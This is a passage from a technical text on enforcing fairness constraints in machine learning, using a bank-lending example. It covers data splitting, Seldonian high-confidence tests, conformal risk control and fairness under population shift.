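| Data set (training cases) | Test error, shared data | Test error, separate data | Setting violation, shared | Setting violation, separate | Test violation, shared | Test violation, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
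| Communities and Crime (1,459) | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Business records (11,560) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult (32,561) | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS (4,110) | 0.353 | 0.378 | −0.005 | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

Separate data helped most on COMPAS, where the violation fell by 0.034 and the error rose by 0.025. On Adult, the constraint had already reduced the test violation from 0.075 to 0.011 with shared data, so separate data could add little. The higher errors on these two data sets probably come mostly from fitting the networks on half as many cases. On COMPAS, the error on the cases used for fitting fell from 0.216 to 0.154 while the test error rose, which suggests more memorization. Cotter and colleagues had chosen networks larger than the tasks needed, because such networks overfit.

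On the business records, Algorithm 3 didn't meet the constraints even on the validation data. Algorithm 4 nearly did, with a violation of 0.003. But its test violation was 0.041, compared with 0.042 for shared data, and its error rose from 0.232 to 0.267. Some of the country constraints were already measured on little data, and splitting the data halves the number of cases for each one. On the other three data sets, Algorithm 4's results followed the same pattern as Algorithm 3's, with test violations falling from 0.029 to 0.006 on COMPAS and from 0.013 to 0.008 on Adult.

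Each data set had a single fixed test set, so averaging over 100 runs removes the effect of how the remaining data was split, but not of which cases happened to be in the test set. The experiments also didn't include a shared-data model trained to a tighter limit, which might have achieved the same violation with lower error.

A simpler way to use validation data is to save the model at intervals during training and keep the one with the lowest validation loss among those that meet the limit. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) uses a rule like this to select models when training classifiers to withstand deliberately altered inputs. Each of its 30 constrained runs produced at least one model within the fairness budget, though this isn't guaranteed in general. If the bank trained entirely on *T* and then checked 100 saved models on *V*, the same argument would give a bound of 0.085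 instead of 0.13, because *V* would be used to choose among fewer candidates.

### Correcting decisions on held-out data

Cotter and colleagues built on an earlier method for equalized odds from *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017). That method also splits the data, but it uses the second part to adjust the finished model's decisions. It first trains a classifier on one half to be as accurate as possible while keeping the gaps between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates below a limit. It then uses the other half to fit just four numbers, which are the probabilities of a final acceptance for each combination of group and initial decision.

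For example, suppose the classifier accepts 80% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B, and 20% of applicants who aren't creditworthy in both groups (invented figures). Keeping a random 86.7% of group A's acceptances and reversing a random 3.3% of its rejections lowers its acceptance rate for creditworthy applicants to 70% and leaves the rate for the rest at 20%. This equalizes the rates by rejecting more creditworthy applicants in group A, without accepting anyone new in group B.

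*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro, proposed the correction step for models trained without any fairness constraint. The step needs only each person's score, group and true label, so a developer can add it to an existing system. Woodworth and colleagues show that correction alone can give a much higher error than necessary. Suppose group membership predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time and an applicant's financial record does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. The most accurate classifier that uses a single input relies on group alone, so the correction can equalize its decisions across groups only by ignoring them, which gives an error of 50%. A classifier that used only the financial record would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 10%.

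Constraining the first step prevents this, because correcting a classifier whose gap is α adds at most α to its error. With high probability, the second step limits the gap on new data to at most a constant times √(ln(1/δ)/(*nP*)), where *P* is the share of the rarest combination of group and label. This bound doesn't depend on the classifier's complexity. Woodworth and colleagues also construct a case in which the first step alone leaves, at least half the time, a population gap that grows with the number of models searched. Up to constants, the two steps together need no more data than detecting a gap of the same size does.

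The method applies to fewer problems than the two-dataset game because it depends on the structure of equalized odds. It also uses group membership in each decision, which a lender may be forbidden to do. If the recorded groups contain noise added for privacy, equalizing rates between them doesn't equalize rates between the real groups. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) modifies the second step to handle this.

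### Training to a tighter limit

A developer can instead keep all the data together and train to a stricter limit than the one promised. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that without this margin, a model has only about a 50% chance of meeting the limit in the population, when the constraint affects the solution and the sample is large compared with the model.

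One possible margin is a bound on the sampling error of every model in the class. This is safe, but Xue and colleagues expect it to be stricter than necessary, and it usually depends on unknown constants. Their preferred margin is proportional to the standard error of the constraint for the model being trained:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n c(x_j;\theta) + z_\alpha\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n} \;\le\; \varepsilon .
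$$

The constant *z*α is 1.645 for a 95% chance of meeting the limit. The bank would train its model to a gap of about 0.039 with equal groups, or 0.031 if only 2,000 of its applications came from group B. For the Adult constraint based on 345 positive cases, the margin would be about 0.026, more than half of the permitted shortfall of 0.045.

The standard-error term can make a convex constraint non-convex, so Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold under every reweighting of the sample within a small distance of equal weights. The worst reweighting puts more weight on cases where the constrained quantity is high, which raises the average by almost exactly the standard-error margin. As the sample grows, the chance of meeting the limit approaches the chosen value. Xue and colleagues argue that splitting the data does not control this chance as precisely.

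Their proof assumes that training converges toward a unique best model as the sample grows, which isn't how an overparameterized network behaves. The margin accounts for the random error of a nearly fixed model but not for memorization. On COMPAS with shared data, the violation rose by 0.043 on average between training and test. A network flexible enough to meet the original limit by fitting chance patterns may meet a tighter one the same way.

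Tightening the constraint can also offset an optimizer's error. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) lowers the limit on a gap in false-positive rates by twice the optimizer's error, so that an approximate solution still meets the original limit. Sampling error needs a separate margin.

### What constrained learning theory guarantees for neural networks

A class of models is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if enough data gives a nearly optimal model with high probability. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), by Chamon and Ribeiro, extends this definition to models that must also nearly satisfy their constraints in the population. It proves that a class learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. For practical training, it proposes alternating between updates to the model and updates to the multipliers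 on its constraints. The approximation error depends on how rich the model class is and how hard the constraints are to meet.

More data doesn't remove that approximation error. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, trace it to a conflict between two requirements. Without convexity, the multipliers identify the right solution only if the class of models is extremely rich, but the class must be limited for sample averages to be reliable for all its models at once. Earlier work used one fixed class for both purposes, whereas they let the class grow with the sample. They describe the remaining error by a single number that depends only on the problem and is zero in favourable cases. Their result covers kernel methods, an older family of models with well-understood complexity, and needs a further assumption about how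 the trained models behave as the amount of data grows.

Even perfect multipliers may not identify a single good model. In the earlier problem of minimizing cos *x* with sin *x* at most ε, choosing π/2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise meets the limit on average and has an average loss of 1 − ε, lower than that of any single permitted *x*. The multipliers describe this mixture, but π/2 itself breaks the limit. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024), by Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, gives conditions under which the last model from training is still nearly feasible. One is that the network is rich enough to approximate a better-behaved class of functions. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) proves that the multipliers converge but notes that it can be difficult to recover a feasible, nearly optimal model from them.

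*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) avoids the mixture by adding a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. While a constraint is active, its term becomes λ*c* + α*c*² instead of λ*c*, where *c* is the violation. With a large enough α, the minimum in the cosine problem moves to the correct answer, arcsin ε. The paper proves that, with high probability, the resulting model violates each constraint by at most ζ, which shrinks as the sample grows. It reports that in a test on COMPAS, flipping a person's recorded gender changed 1.5% of predictions, down from 7.6%. Random mixtures from ordinary Lagrangian training did about as well, but a developer would have to store and deploy several models.

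The guarantee on violations comes almost entirely from an assumption. Boero and colleagues define ζ as a bound on the difference between sample and population averages for every setting of the network's parameters at once. A model that meets its limit on the sample can therefore exceed it by at most ζ in the population, however it was trained. But ζ may be too large to be informative for a network that can memorize its training data. The theorem also assumes that training finds a global minimum and that the losses are twice differentiable in the parameters, which excludes standard ReLU networks. For a large network, these theories give good reasons to prefer one training method over another, but evidence that a limit will hold must still come from held-out cases.

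### Choosing a method when data are scarce

When a model has few parameters, there are strong reasons to tighten the limit instead of splitting the data. Tightening the limit uses every case both to train the model and to enforce the constraint, needs no random decisions, and satisfies the assumptions behind the standard-error margin more closely. Splitting would raise the model's error and, because only half the cases would be used to estimate each constraint, increase the standard error of that estimate by 41%.

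Separate data make more sense for a network that can memorize its training cases, especially if it has only a few constraints. The benefit can be large with only about 4,000 cases, as it was on COMPAS. It can vanish when many constraints each depend on a small group, as it did on the business records, and the developer then needs more cases from those groups.

The split doesn't have to be even. If the bank has 18,000 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B, an even split puts 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B in the validation part, and the measured gap has a standard error of 0.016. If the validation part instead has 2,000 from A and 1,000 from B, the standard error rises to 0.019, and the bank can use 7,000 more applications to fit the model. The bank would then have to weight the training cases to restore the groups' true proportions.

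Post-hoc correction is attractive for equalized odds when the system may use group membership, because it has to fit only four numbers to the held-out data. But if those data include only 50 creditworthy applicants from group B, an estimated true-positive rate near 0.7 for them has a standard error of 0.065. With that much error, neither post-hoc correction nor a validation-set multiplier can reliably enforce a tolerance of 0.05.

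## Testing a constraint with a stated error probability

Tightening the limit and setting multipliers on separate data both make a violation less likely, but they always produce a model, however weak the evidence that it meets the limit. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that can decline to produce one. They called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines the unwanted behaviour, a tolerance for it and an error probability δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

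$$\mathbb{P}_D\big(\text{violation of } a(D) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here *D* is the whole data set, *a*(*D*) is whatever the algorithm returns after training on it, and the violation is the true value in the population. The requirement applies to the algorithm, so its designer has to prove that it holds before anyone uses the algorithm on real data.

### The candidate and the test

The algorithm splits the data into two parts, one to choose a single candidate model and one to test it. The paper's regression algorithm uses 20% of the cases for the choice and 80% for the test. The algorithm searches the first part for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the test. It then uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on how much the candidate violates the constraint. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution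 Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the test. As with validation data in the two-dataset game, the number of model parameters doesn't affect the guarantee, because the candidate doesn't depend on the test cases. A poor choice of candidate leads to more refusals but doesn't raise the error probability above δ.

For a cost between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that is valid at every sample size:

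$$\text{upper bound} = \hat c + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Suppose the candidate's mean cost on the held-out cases is 0.06, the tolerance is 0.08 and δ is 0.05. The last column gives the chance that a model whose true mean cost is 0.06 passes, if each case has a cost of either 0 or 1.

| Held-out cases | Margin | Upper bound | Answer | Chance that such a model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
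| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.087 | Refused | 8% |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.077 | Returned | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.072 | Returned | over 99% |

The measured cost is the same in every row, and it clears the tolerance once there are about 3,750 cases.

Testing a limit on the gap between groups takes more data. The regression algorithm pairs each person from one group with a person from the other and bounds the average difference in both directions, with a δ/2 risk of error in each. If the bank used this method and kept 80% of its 20,000 applications for the test, it would have 8,000 pairs with equal groups. The difference between two decisions runs from −1 to 1, which doubles the margin to 0.030, so the model would pass only with a measured gap of 0.02 or less. If only 2,000 applications came from group B, there would be 1,600 pairs and a margin of 0.068, and even a model with a measured gap of zero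 would fail.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it allows for the largest possible variance, so Thomas and colleagues also built "quasi-Seldonian" versions that use Student's t-test, which estimates the variance from the data. In the worked example, the t-test gives an upper bound of at most 0.069 with 2,000 cases, and the model passes. In a synthetic task of predicting job applicants' aptitude, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, and the t-test version around 10,000.

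The t-test relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, which fails when harm is rare. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1%, the true rate of harm is 0.2% and there are 1,000 test cases. With probability 13.5%, none of them shows any harm. The estimated variance and the upper bound are then both zero, so the model passes. The real error probability is therefore at least 13.5%, instead of the stated 5%. When no case shows harm, an exact binomial upper bound would be 0.3%, which is above the tolerance, so the model would fail.

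Public tests of chatbots have the same difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand has a 73% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public test suite. Reducing that chance below 5% would take more than 2,995 prompts.

### Experiments with grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested quasi-Seldonian regression on 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. The constraint allowed the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all favoured men, by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The three quasi-Seldonian variants had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, but slightly larger errors overall. Linear regression with an added penalty had a gap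 of 0.26 when the penalty's weight was 0.1 and 0.04 when it was 1.0. Meeting the constraint this way therefore depended on finding a suitable weight.

The quasi-Seldonian variants returned a model in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out a single student, so the training sets were almost identical. The runs don't show how often the method would fail on fresh data.

A second experiment, on predicting whether a student's average grade would be 3.0 or higher, provides better evidence. It used five fairness definitions, including demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.15 and equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.2. For each definition and training-set size, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training sets and checked the resulting models on a larger set of other students. Both the Hoeffding and the t-test versions violated the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Fairlearn and Fairness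 Constraints, two earlier methods without such a test, often returned unfair models when trained on small samples, even for definitions they were designed to enforce. However, the low failure rates on small samples partly reflect how often the Seldonian methods returned no model, since a trial with no model can't violate the constraint.

The third experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. The task was to improve the formula that sets a patient's insulin dose before meals. The constraint was that the new doses must not increase a measure of low blood sugar relative to the current treatment. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned doses that violated this constraint, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. A standard algorithm often returned doses that increased low blood sugar, although its reward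 penalized this. Zero failures in 200 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.5% for the one simulated patient tested.

### What the error probability refers to

Thomas and colleagues explain δ by supposing that a developer collects many complete data sets and runs the algorithm on each. At most about a fraction δ of the results would violate the constraint, counting refusals to return a model as results that comply. The value δ can't be the probability that a particular returned model is unsafe, because that model either violates the constraint or does not.

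This matters most when the algorithm refuses often. Suppose that training almost always produces a candidate slightly above the limit and that such a candidate passes the test 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 data sets, about 50 lead to a returned model, and nearly all of those models violate the limit. The algorithm still keeps its promise. In general,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}\mid\text{model returned}) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\mathbb{P}(\text{model returned})} .$$

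*Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a paper on selecting safe training data for reinforcement learning, reports this ratio alongside its certificates. With δ = 0.05, if an algorithm returns a model 90% of the time, the violation rate among returned models is at most 5.6%. If it returns a model 10% of the time, the rate can reach 50%. A developer with one data set doesn't know the return rate, but can estimate it by simulation before running the test.

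Each constraint also has its own δ, so a developer who wants a single overall error probability has to divide it among the constraints, as in the earlier example with 19.

### Testing again after a refusal

Adjusting the training after a refusal and testing the new candidate on the same held-out cases carries the same risk as picking the best-looking of several models on one sample. If ten candidates all slightly exceed the limit and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 40% of the time. The bank may also use what it learned from earlier results to adjust later candidates, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that such reuse invalidates the guarantee.

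The damage this does depends on what the developer learns from each refusal. Suppose the bank sees only the word "refused", stops at the first acceptance and allows itself ten attempts. The tenth candidate can then depend on the held-out cases only through nine refusals, so in effect the bank is testing a list of ten candidates fixed in advance. Dividing δ by ten gives each candidate a risk of 0.5% and keeps the total at 5%. In the worked example, this raises the number of cases needed from about 3,750 to about 6,620. If the bank also sees each measured cost, its next candidate can depend on the data in far more ways, and dividing δ by ten is no longer enough to keep the total risk at 5%.

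*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops this idea for updates to medical software. It treats all possible sequences of updates and test results as a tree and limits the chance of approving an unacceptable update anywhere in it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an earlier method that also prevents overfitting by restricting what the held-out data reveal.

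*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tests such a scheme on AI agents that repeatedly revise themselves. The component that proposes revisions receives only a pass or fail result for each one. Over ten runs with 10,000 evaluation cases, the test rejected all nine proposals that brought no real improvement, and none of the 47 updates it accepted was a false improvement. When the experimenters accepted every proposal without testing, they let in six false improvements across five of ten runs. Zero errors in 47 accepted updates is still compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

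Raising δ after a model fails the test also invalidates the guarantee. *Certified Safety Curation* warns that rerunning a failed test with δ = 0.5 would produce something that looks like a certificate but offers no protection at the original level. Reporting a weaker limit is legitimate, because a single upper bound covers every tolerance at once. The developer whose model was refused at 0.08 can state with 95% confidence that the model's cost is at most 0.087. Someone other than the developer may need to decide whether 0.087 is acceptable.

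### Cases from the same source

The test also assumes that the held-out cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the model meets in use. Suppose a model has a true mean cost of 0.06 and passes the test on 5,000 cases. After deployment, a tenth of the cases come from a new group with a mean cost of 0.30. The overall mean cost rises to 0.084, which is above the tolerance.

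Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, found that most fairness methods assume identical training and deployment populations. The experiments on student grades rely on the same assumption, since their training and evaluation sets came from one pool of students. The certificate in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) covers only a stated range of inputs and requires a separate monitor to detect inputs outside it. Shifty, an algorithm developed after the Seldonian test, extends that test to some kinds of shift between training and deployment.

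Dependence between cases can invalidate the margin even when the source stays the same. If the 5,000 cases are ten transactions from each of 500 customers, only the customers are independent. Averaging each customer's costs first gives 500 independent values and a margin of 0.055, which raises the upper bound from 0.077 to 0.115. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies software that cleans up industrial images, similarly warns against treating overlapping parts of one image as separate cases. When cases arrive as a dependent stream, *StreamLTT* (2026) keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe policy at or below δ, but only if each test is valid for that kind of dependence.

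The stated error probability also holds only if the measured cost is the true cost. High-confidence RLHF applies a similar test to chatbots, but it bounds a score from a learned cost model, which may differ from the true cost.

### Learn then Test and conformal risk control

Often the developer has a finished model and needs only to choose a setting, such as the score above which a filter blocks an answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible setting as a hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. They compute a p-value for each, which is a bound on the chance of seeing a cost this low if the hypothesis were true. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the simplest version, based on Hoeffding's inequality. When the measured cost ĉ is below the limit ε, it is

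$$p = e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\hat c)^2} .$$

In the worked example, *p* is 0.20 with 2,000 cases and 0.018 with 5,000, so comparing it with 0.05 gives the same answers as before.

With 100 settings, the developer can accept those with *p* below 0.05/100. The developer can avoid this stricter threshold by fixing an order in advance, usually from the most cautious setting to the least, testing each at the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure. This procedure accepts an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The developer may then use the same data to choose the best-performing accepted setting. If no setting passes, the method abstains, as a Seldonian algorithm does.

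Angelopoulos and colleagues also use a tighter inequality, Hoeffding–Bentkus, that is still valid at every sample size. It reduces the p-value for 2,000 cases from 0.20 to about 0.001. The refusal in the worked example was therefore due to a loose bound, and the tighter one avoids it without relying on the t-test's approximation.

Conformal risk control, the method used earlier to outline growths in the gut, promises less and demands less. It chooses the least cautious setting for which

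$$\frac{n\hat c+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon .$$

The added 1 stands for a new case with the worst possible cost. If the new case were already in the data, we could choose a setting that keeps the average cost over all *n* + 1 cases at or below ε. The new case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected cost would also be at most ε. The actual rule gives the new case the worst possible cost, so the setting it produces is at least as cautious. If more caution never raises the cost of any case, the expected cost is still at most ε.

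The next table compares the methods on 2,000 yes-or-no costs with a limit of 0.08.

| Method | Largest measured mean it accepts | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.0795 | Mean cost within the limit, averaged over data sets |
| Student's t-test | 0.071 | About 95% of data sets lead to compliance |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.067 | At least 95% do |
| Hoeffding | 0.053 | At least 95% do |
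| Hoeffding, any of 100 settings | 0.036 | At least 95% do, whichever accepted setting is used |

Conformal risk control needs almost no margin because data sets that lead to a low loss can offset those that lead to a violation, as with the gut images.

The assumption that more caution never raises the loss often fails. If a filter answers only when it is confident, a higher threshold can remove more correct answers than wrong ones and so increase the error rate among the rest. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original rule "can fail arbitrarily badly" in such cases. When the loss rises and falls across settings, the first setting that appears to meet the limit may do so only by chance.

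Angelopoulos shows that the promise still holds, with an extra term, if the choice of setting is stable, meaning that removing one case hardly changes the resulting risk. For general losses, the extra term is about 0.054 with 2,000 cases and a grid of 101 settings. Learn then Test, using Hoeffding's inequality, gives a 95% guarantee over the same grid with a smaller margin of 0.044. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, likewise find that the excess over the limit grows with √(ln *m*/*n*) for *m* settings and *n* cases, so a fine grid requires a large sample. The correction can be much smaller when losses change smoothly with the setting.

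### The cost of refusing

A refusal can do harm. While the bank collects more data, it may turn away borrowers whom the new model would have accepted, and a patient may stay on a poorly adjusted insulin dose. An algorithm that always refuses satisfies every Seldonian constraint, so a low failure rate means little unless the developer also reports how often the algorithm returns a model. UMass' *AI Safety*, an introduction by the algorithm's developers, makes a related argument that they require high probability because an algorithm that needed certainty could not act at all.

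Thomas and colleagues reply that a shortage of data is no reason to use a method without guarantees. A refusal by their algorithm means that the evidence is insufficient or that the request is impossible, as when a user demands two definitions of fairness that no model can satisfy at once. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, they suggest keeping the existing solution after a refusal. They accept that the approach may not work where a new decision is unavoidable.

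The reply is convincing when the existing solution is known to be acceptable, as with a treatment that a doctor already supervises. Even then, the strength of a refusal as evidence about the model depends on the size of the test. With 2,000 cases and Hoeffding's inequality, a model with a true cost of 0.06 had only an 8% chance of passing, so a refusal was very likely before the test began. With 10,000 cases, a refusal would be strong evidence that the true cost was above 0.06. The developer should calculate the chance of passing before collecting the data and report the upper bound along with any refusal.

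Some applications also allow a compromise between the old policy and the new one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and an optimized policy of unknown safety. The method limits how much more likely any action may become than it was under the safe policy, and uses costs recorded under the safe policy to decide how far to raise that limit. It starts with the strictest limit and stops before the first setting that appears to exceed the tolerance. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved the results because fewer trials were wasted on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee covers only the expected cost. It accounts for the change in the system's own behaviour but assumes that the environment stays the same.

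The reply is weaker when nobody has tested the existing solution. If the bank's current lending rule has a gap of 0.10, refusing a new model with a likely gap of 0.04 keeps the larger gap in place. The bank can test the current rule on the same held-out applications if it divides δ between the two tests. Without that comparison, a refusal is no evidence that the current rule is safer than the new model.

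## Judging whether a fairness constraint will hold for a different population

If the bank opens branches in a new region, or a recession hits its old one, the acceptance gap among new applicants can exceed 0.05 even though the test on held-out cases was sound. What has changed in the population determines how far the gap moves and whether anyone could have predicted the move.

### Kinds of shift

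*X* stands for an applicant's features, *Y* for the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and *G* for the applicant's group. The classifier stays the same throughout. The table shows four ways the population can change and how each affects the two fairness gaps.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Features within a group, *P*(*X* given *G*) | *P*(*Y* given *X*, *G*) | Can change | Can change |
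| Label | Repayment rate within a group, *P*(*Y* given *G*) | *P*(*X* given *Y*, *G*) | Can change | Unchanged |
| Demographic | Group shares, *P*(*G*) | *P*(*X*, *Y* given *G*) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correlation | How well group predicts repayment | Usually *P*(*X* given *Y*, *G*) | Can change | Unchanged if *P*(*X* given *Y*, *G*) is fixed |

Under covariate shift, a bank might attract younger applicants, but an applicant with a given record is as likely to repay as before. Under label shift, fewer applicants would repay, but those who repay would have the same kinds of records as before. Correlation shift overlaps with label shift. If two groups of equal size both had a 70% repayment rate, and the rates change to 75% in one and 65% in the other, the overall rate is still 70%, but group membership now predicts repayment.

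Both gaps compare rates within groups, so the number of people in each group doesn't affect them. If women fall from half of all applicants to a tenth, and the women who apply are otherwise like those who applied before, the model accepts the same share of them. A change in demographic shares affects the gaps only when it involves an attribute, such as region, other than the one the constraint protects.

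### A gap that appears without any change in the classifier

Suppose the bank's model accepts 60% of women in region A and 40% of women in region B, and 50% of men in both. At first, half of the women who apply live in A, so the model accepts 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 50% of women, and the gap between men and women is zero. Later, only a fifth of the women who apply live in A. The acceptance rates within each region haven't changed, but the model now accepts 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 44% of women, and the gap is 0.06, above the tolerance.

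The model had a gap of 0.10 in each region from the start, but the gaps were in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. A separate limit for each region would have detected them, but the overall gap could still grow when the population changed. If the model accepted 60% of both men and women in A and 40% of both in B, the regional gaps would be zero. The overall gap would still reach 0.06 if women moved to B in the same proportions while men remained evenly split. Regional limits keep the overall gap within the tolerance only if men and women have the same regional mix or if acceptance rates hardly differ between regions.

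### Changes in repayment rates

A recession can have the same effect without anyone moving. Suppose that, in both groups, the model accepts 80% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, and that 70% of each group would repay. It then accepts 62% of each group. If the repayment rate in group B falls to 60%, the model accepts 56% of group B, and the gap in acceptance rates is again 0.06. In both groups it still accepts 80% of those who would repay, so equal opportunity holds exactly.

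Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this kind of change. Their analysis rests on a simple identity for each group *g*:

$$\text{acceptance rate}_g = \pi_g\,\text{TPR}_g + (1-\pi_g)\,\text{FPR}_g .$$

Here π is the share of the group that would repay, TPR is the true-positive rate (0.8 in the example) and FPR is the false-positive rate (0.2). If *P*(*X* given *Y*, *G*) is fixed, so are TPR and FPR, and only π changes. When the repayment rate falls by one point, the acceptance rate falls by TPR − FPR, or 0.6 points here. A more accurate model has a larger TPR − FPR, which makes demographic parity more fragile under label shift.

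It follows from the same identity that a model that does better than chance in both groups can have exactly equal acceptance rates before and after the shift only if the two groups' repayment rates change in one particular ratio. In the example, where TPR − FPR is the same for both groups, the two rates would have to change by the same number of points. If the constraint allows a gap of up to 0.05 and the gap starts at zero, one group's repayment rate can move by 0.05/0.6, or about 8 points, before the gap exceeds the limit.

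In Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic experiments, the equalized-odds gap stayed near 0.03 however large the shift, while the acceptance gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. They also resampled the Adult census income dataset to change the share of high earners in each of two groups. A model left unchanged after training had an acceptance gap of 0.149 when the new shares were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when they were 8% and 45%. Because they built these shifts to satisfy their assumption, the results confirm the algebra but don't show how real populations change.

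Real recessions probably violate the assumption. Reliable borrowers may run down their savings and look riskier than before, even though they would still repay. If the model then accepted only 72% of the reliable borrowers in group B, the equal opportunity gap would be 0.08. Before relying on equal opportunity to hold when repayment rates change, the bank should check whether its reliable borrowers will still look the same in its data.

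### Bounds on how far the gap can move

A developer who can't say how the population will change may still be able to limit how much. Suppose that each group's distribution of features moves by at most *t* in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. "The model accepts this applicant" is one such event, so each group's acceptance rate moves by at most *t*. The rates can move in opposite directions, and therefore

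$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + 2t .$$

The bound holds for any kind of shift, but *t* must be small for it to be useful. To guarantee that a gap of 0.04 stays within 0.05, the bank would need *t* to be at most 0.005. The same argument works for equal opportunity if *t* is defined for the people in each group who would repay.

In the region example, women's distribution moved by 0.3 and men's didn't move, so the gap could have grown by up to 0.3. It grew by only 0.06 because the model's acceptance rates for women in the two regions differed by 0.2, and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Growth of 0.3 would require a model that accepts every woman in region A and none in region B.

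Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived tighter bounds for particular cases. Let β be a group's old acceptance rate, and let ω(*x*) be the weight that turns its old distribution into its new one, meaning the new probability of features *x* divided by the old probability. Under covariate shift,

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\operatorname{Var}(\omega_g)} .$$

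The bound holds because the change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between the weight and the decision, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no decision with mean β has standard deviation √(β(1 − β)). For women in the region example, the weight is 0.4 in A and 1.6 in B, with a variance of 0.36, so the bound is √(0.25 × 0.36) = 0.30, the same as the earlier bound. It improves on the earlier bound when acceptance is rare or nearly universal. With an acceptance rate of 10%, the same weights would give 0.18.

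For label shift between two groups, Chen and colleagues assume that each group's repayment rate moves by at most *B*. The gap then grows by at most *B* times the absolute difference between each group's TPR and FPR, summed over both groups. With *B* = 0.1 and the rates from the recession example, this bound is 0.12. The gap grows by that much if one group's repayment rate rises by 10 points while the other's falls by 10. If both fall by 10 points, the gap doesn't change, but the bound is still 0.12 because it ignores direction.

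Each of these bounds fails if the shift is larger than the developer assumed. The developer could base that assumption on the largest change in any past year or the largest difference between existing branches, but neither covers an unprecedented change. Chen and colleagues also note that when covariate and label shift happen together, the developer can't combine the two bounds without information about the populations in between.

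The classifier can itself cause the shift when applicants respond to it. In one model, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those just below the threshold try to raise them. The closer they are to the threshold, the more likely they are to succeed. If everyone within 0.1 below the threshold tries, half of them succeed on average, which raises the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points. If only one group can make the effort, a classifier that started with equal acceptance rates ends up with a 5-point gap between groups.

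### Evidence from US census data

The same 2022 paper compared its bounds with real changes in income data from the American Community Survey. The data covered about 1.6 million people in all 50 states between 2014 and 2018, and came from a package that Ding and colleagues released in 2021 to replace the Adult dataset. Chen and colleagues trained simple threshold classifiers to predict who earned more than $50,000 from ten features, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained on one state and tested on other states in the same year, or trained on a state's 2014 data and tested on its 2018 data.

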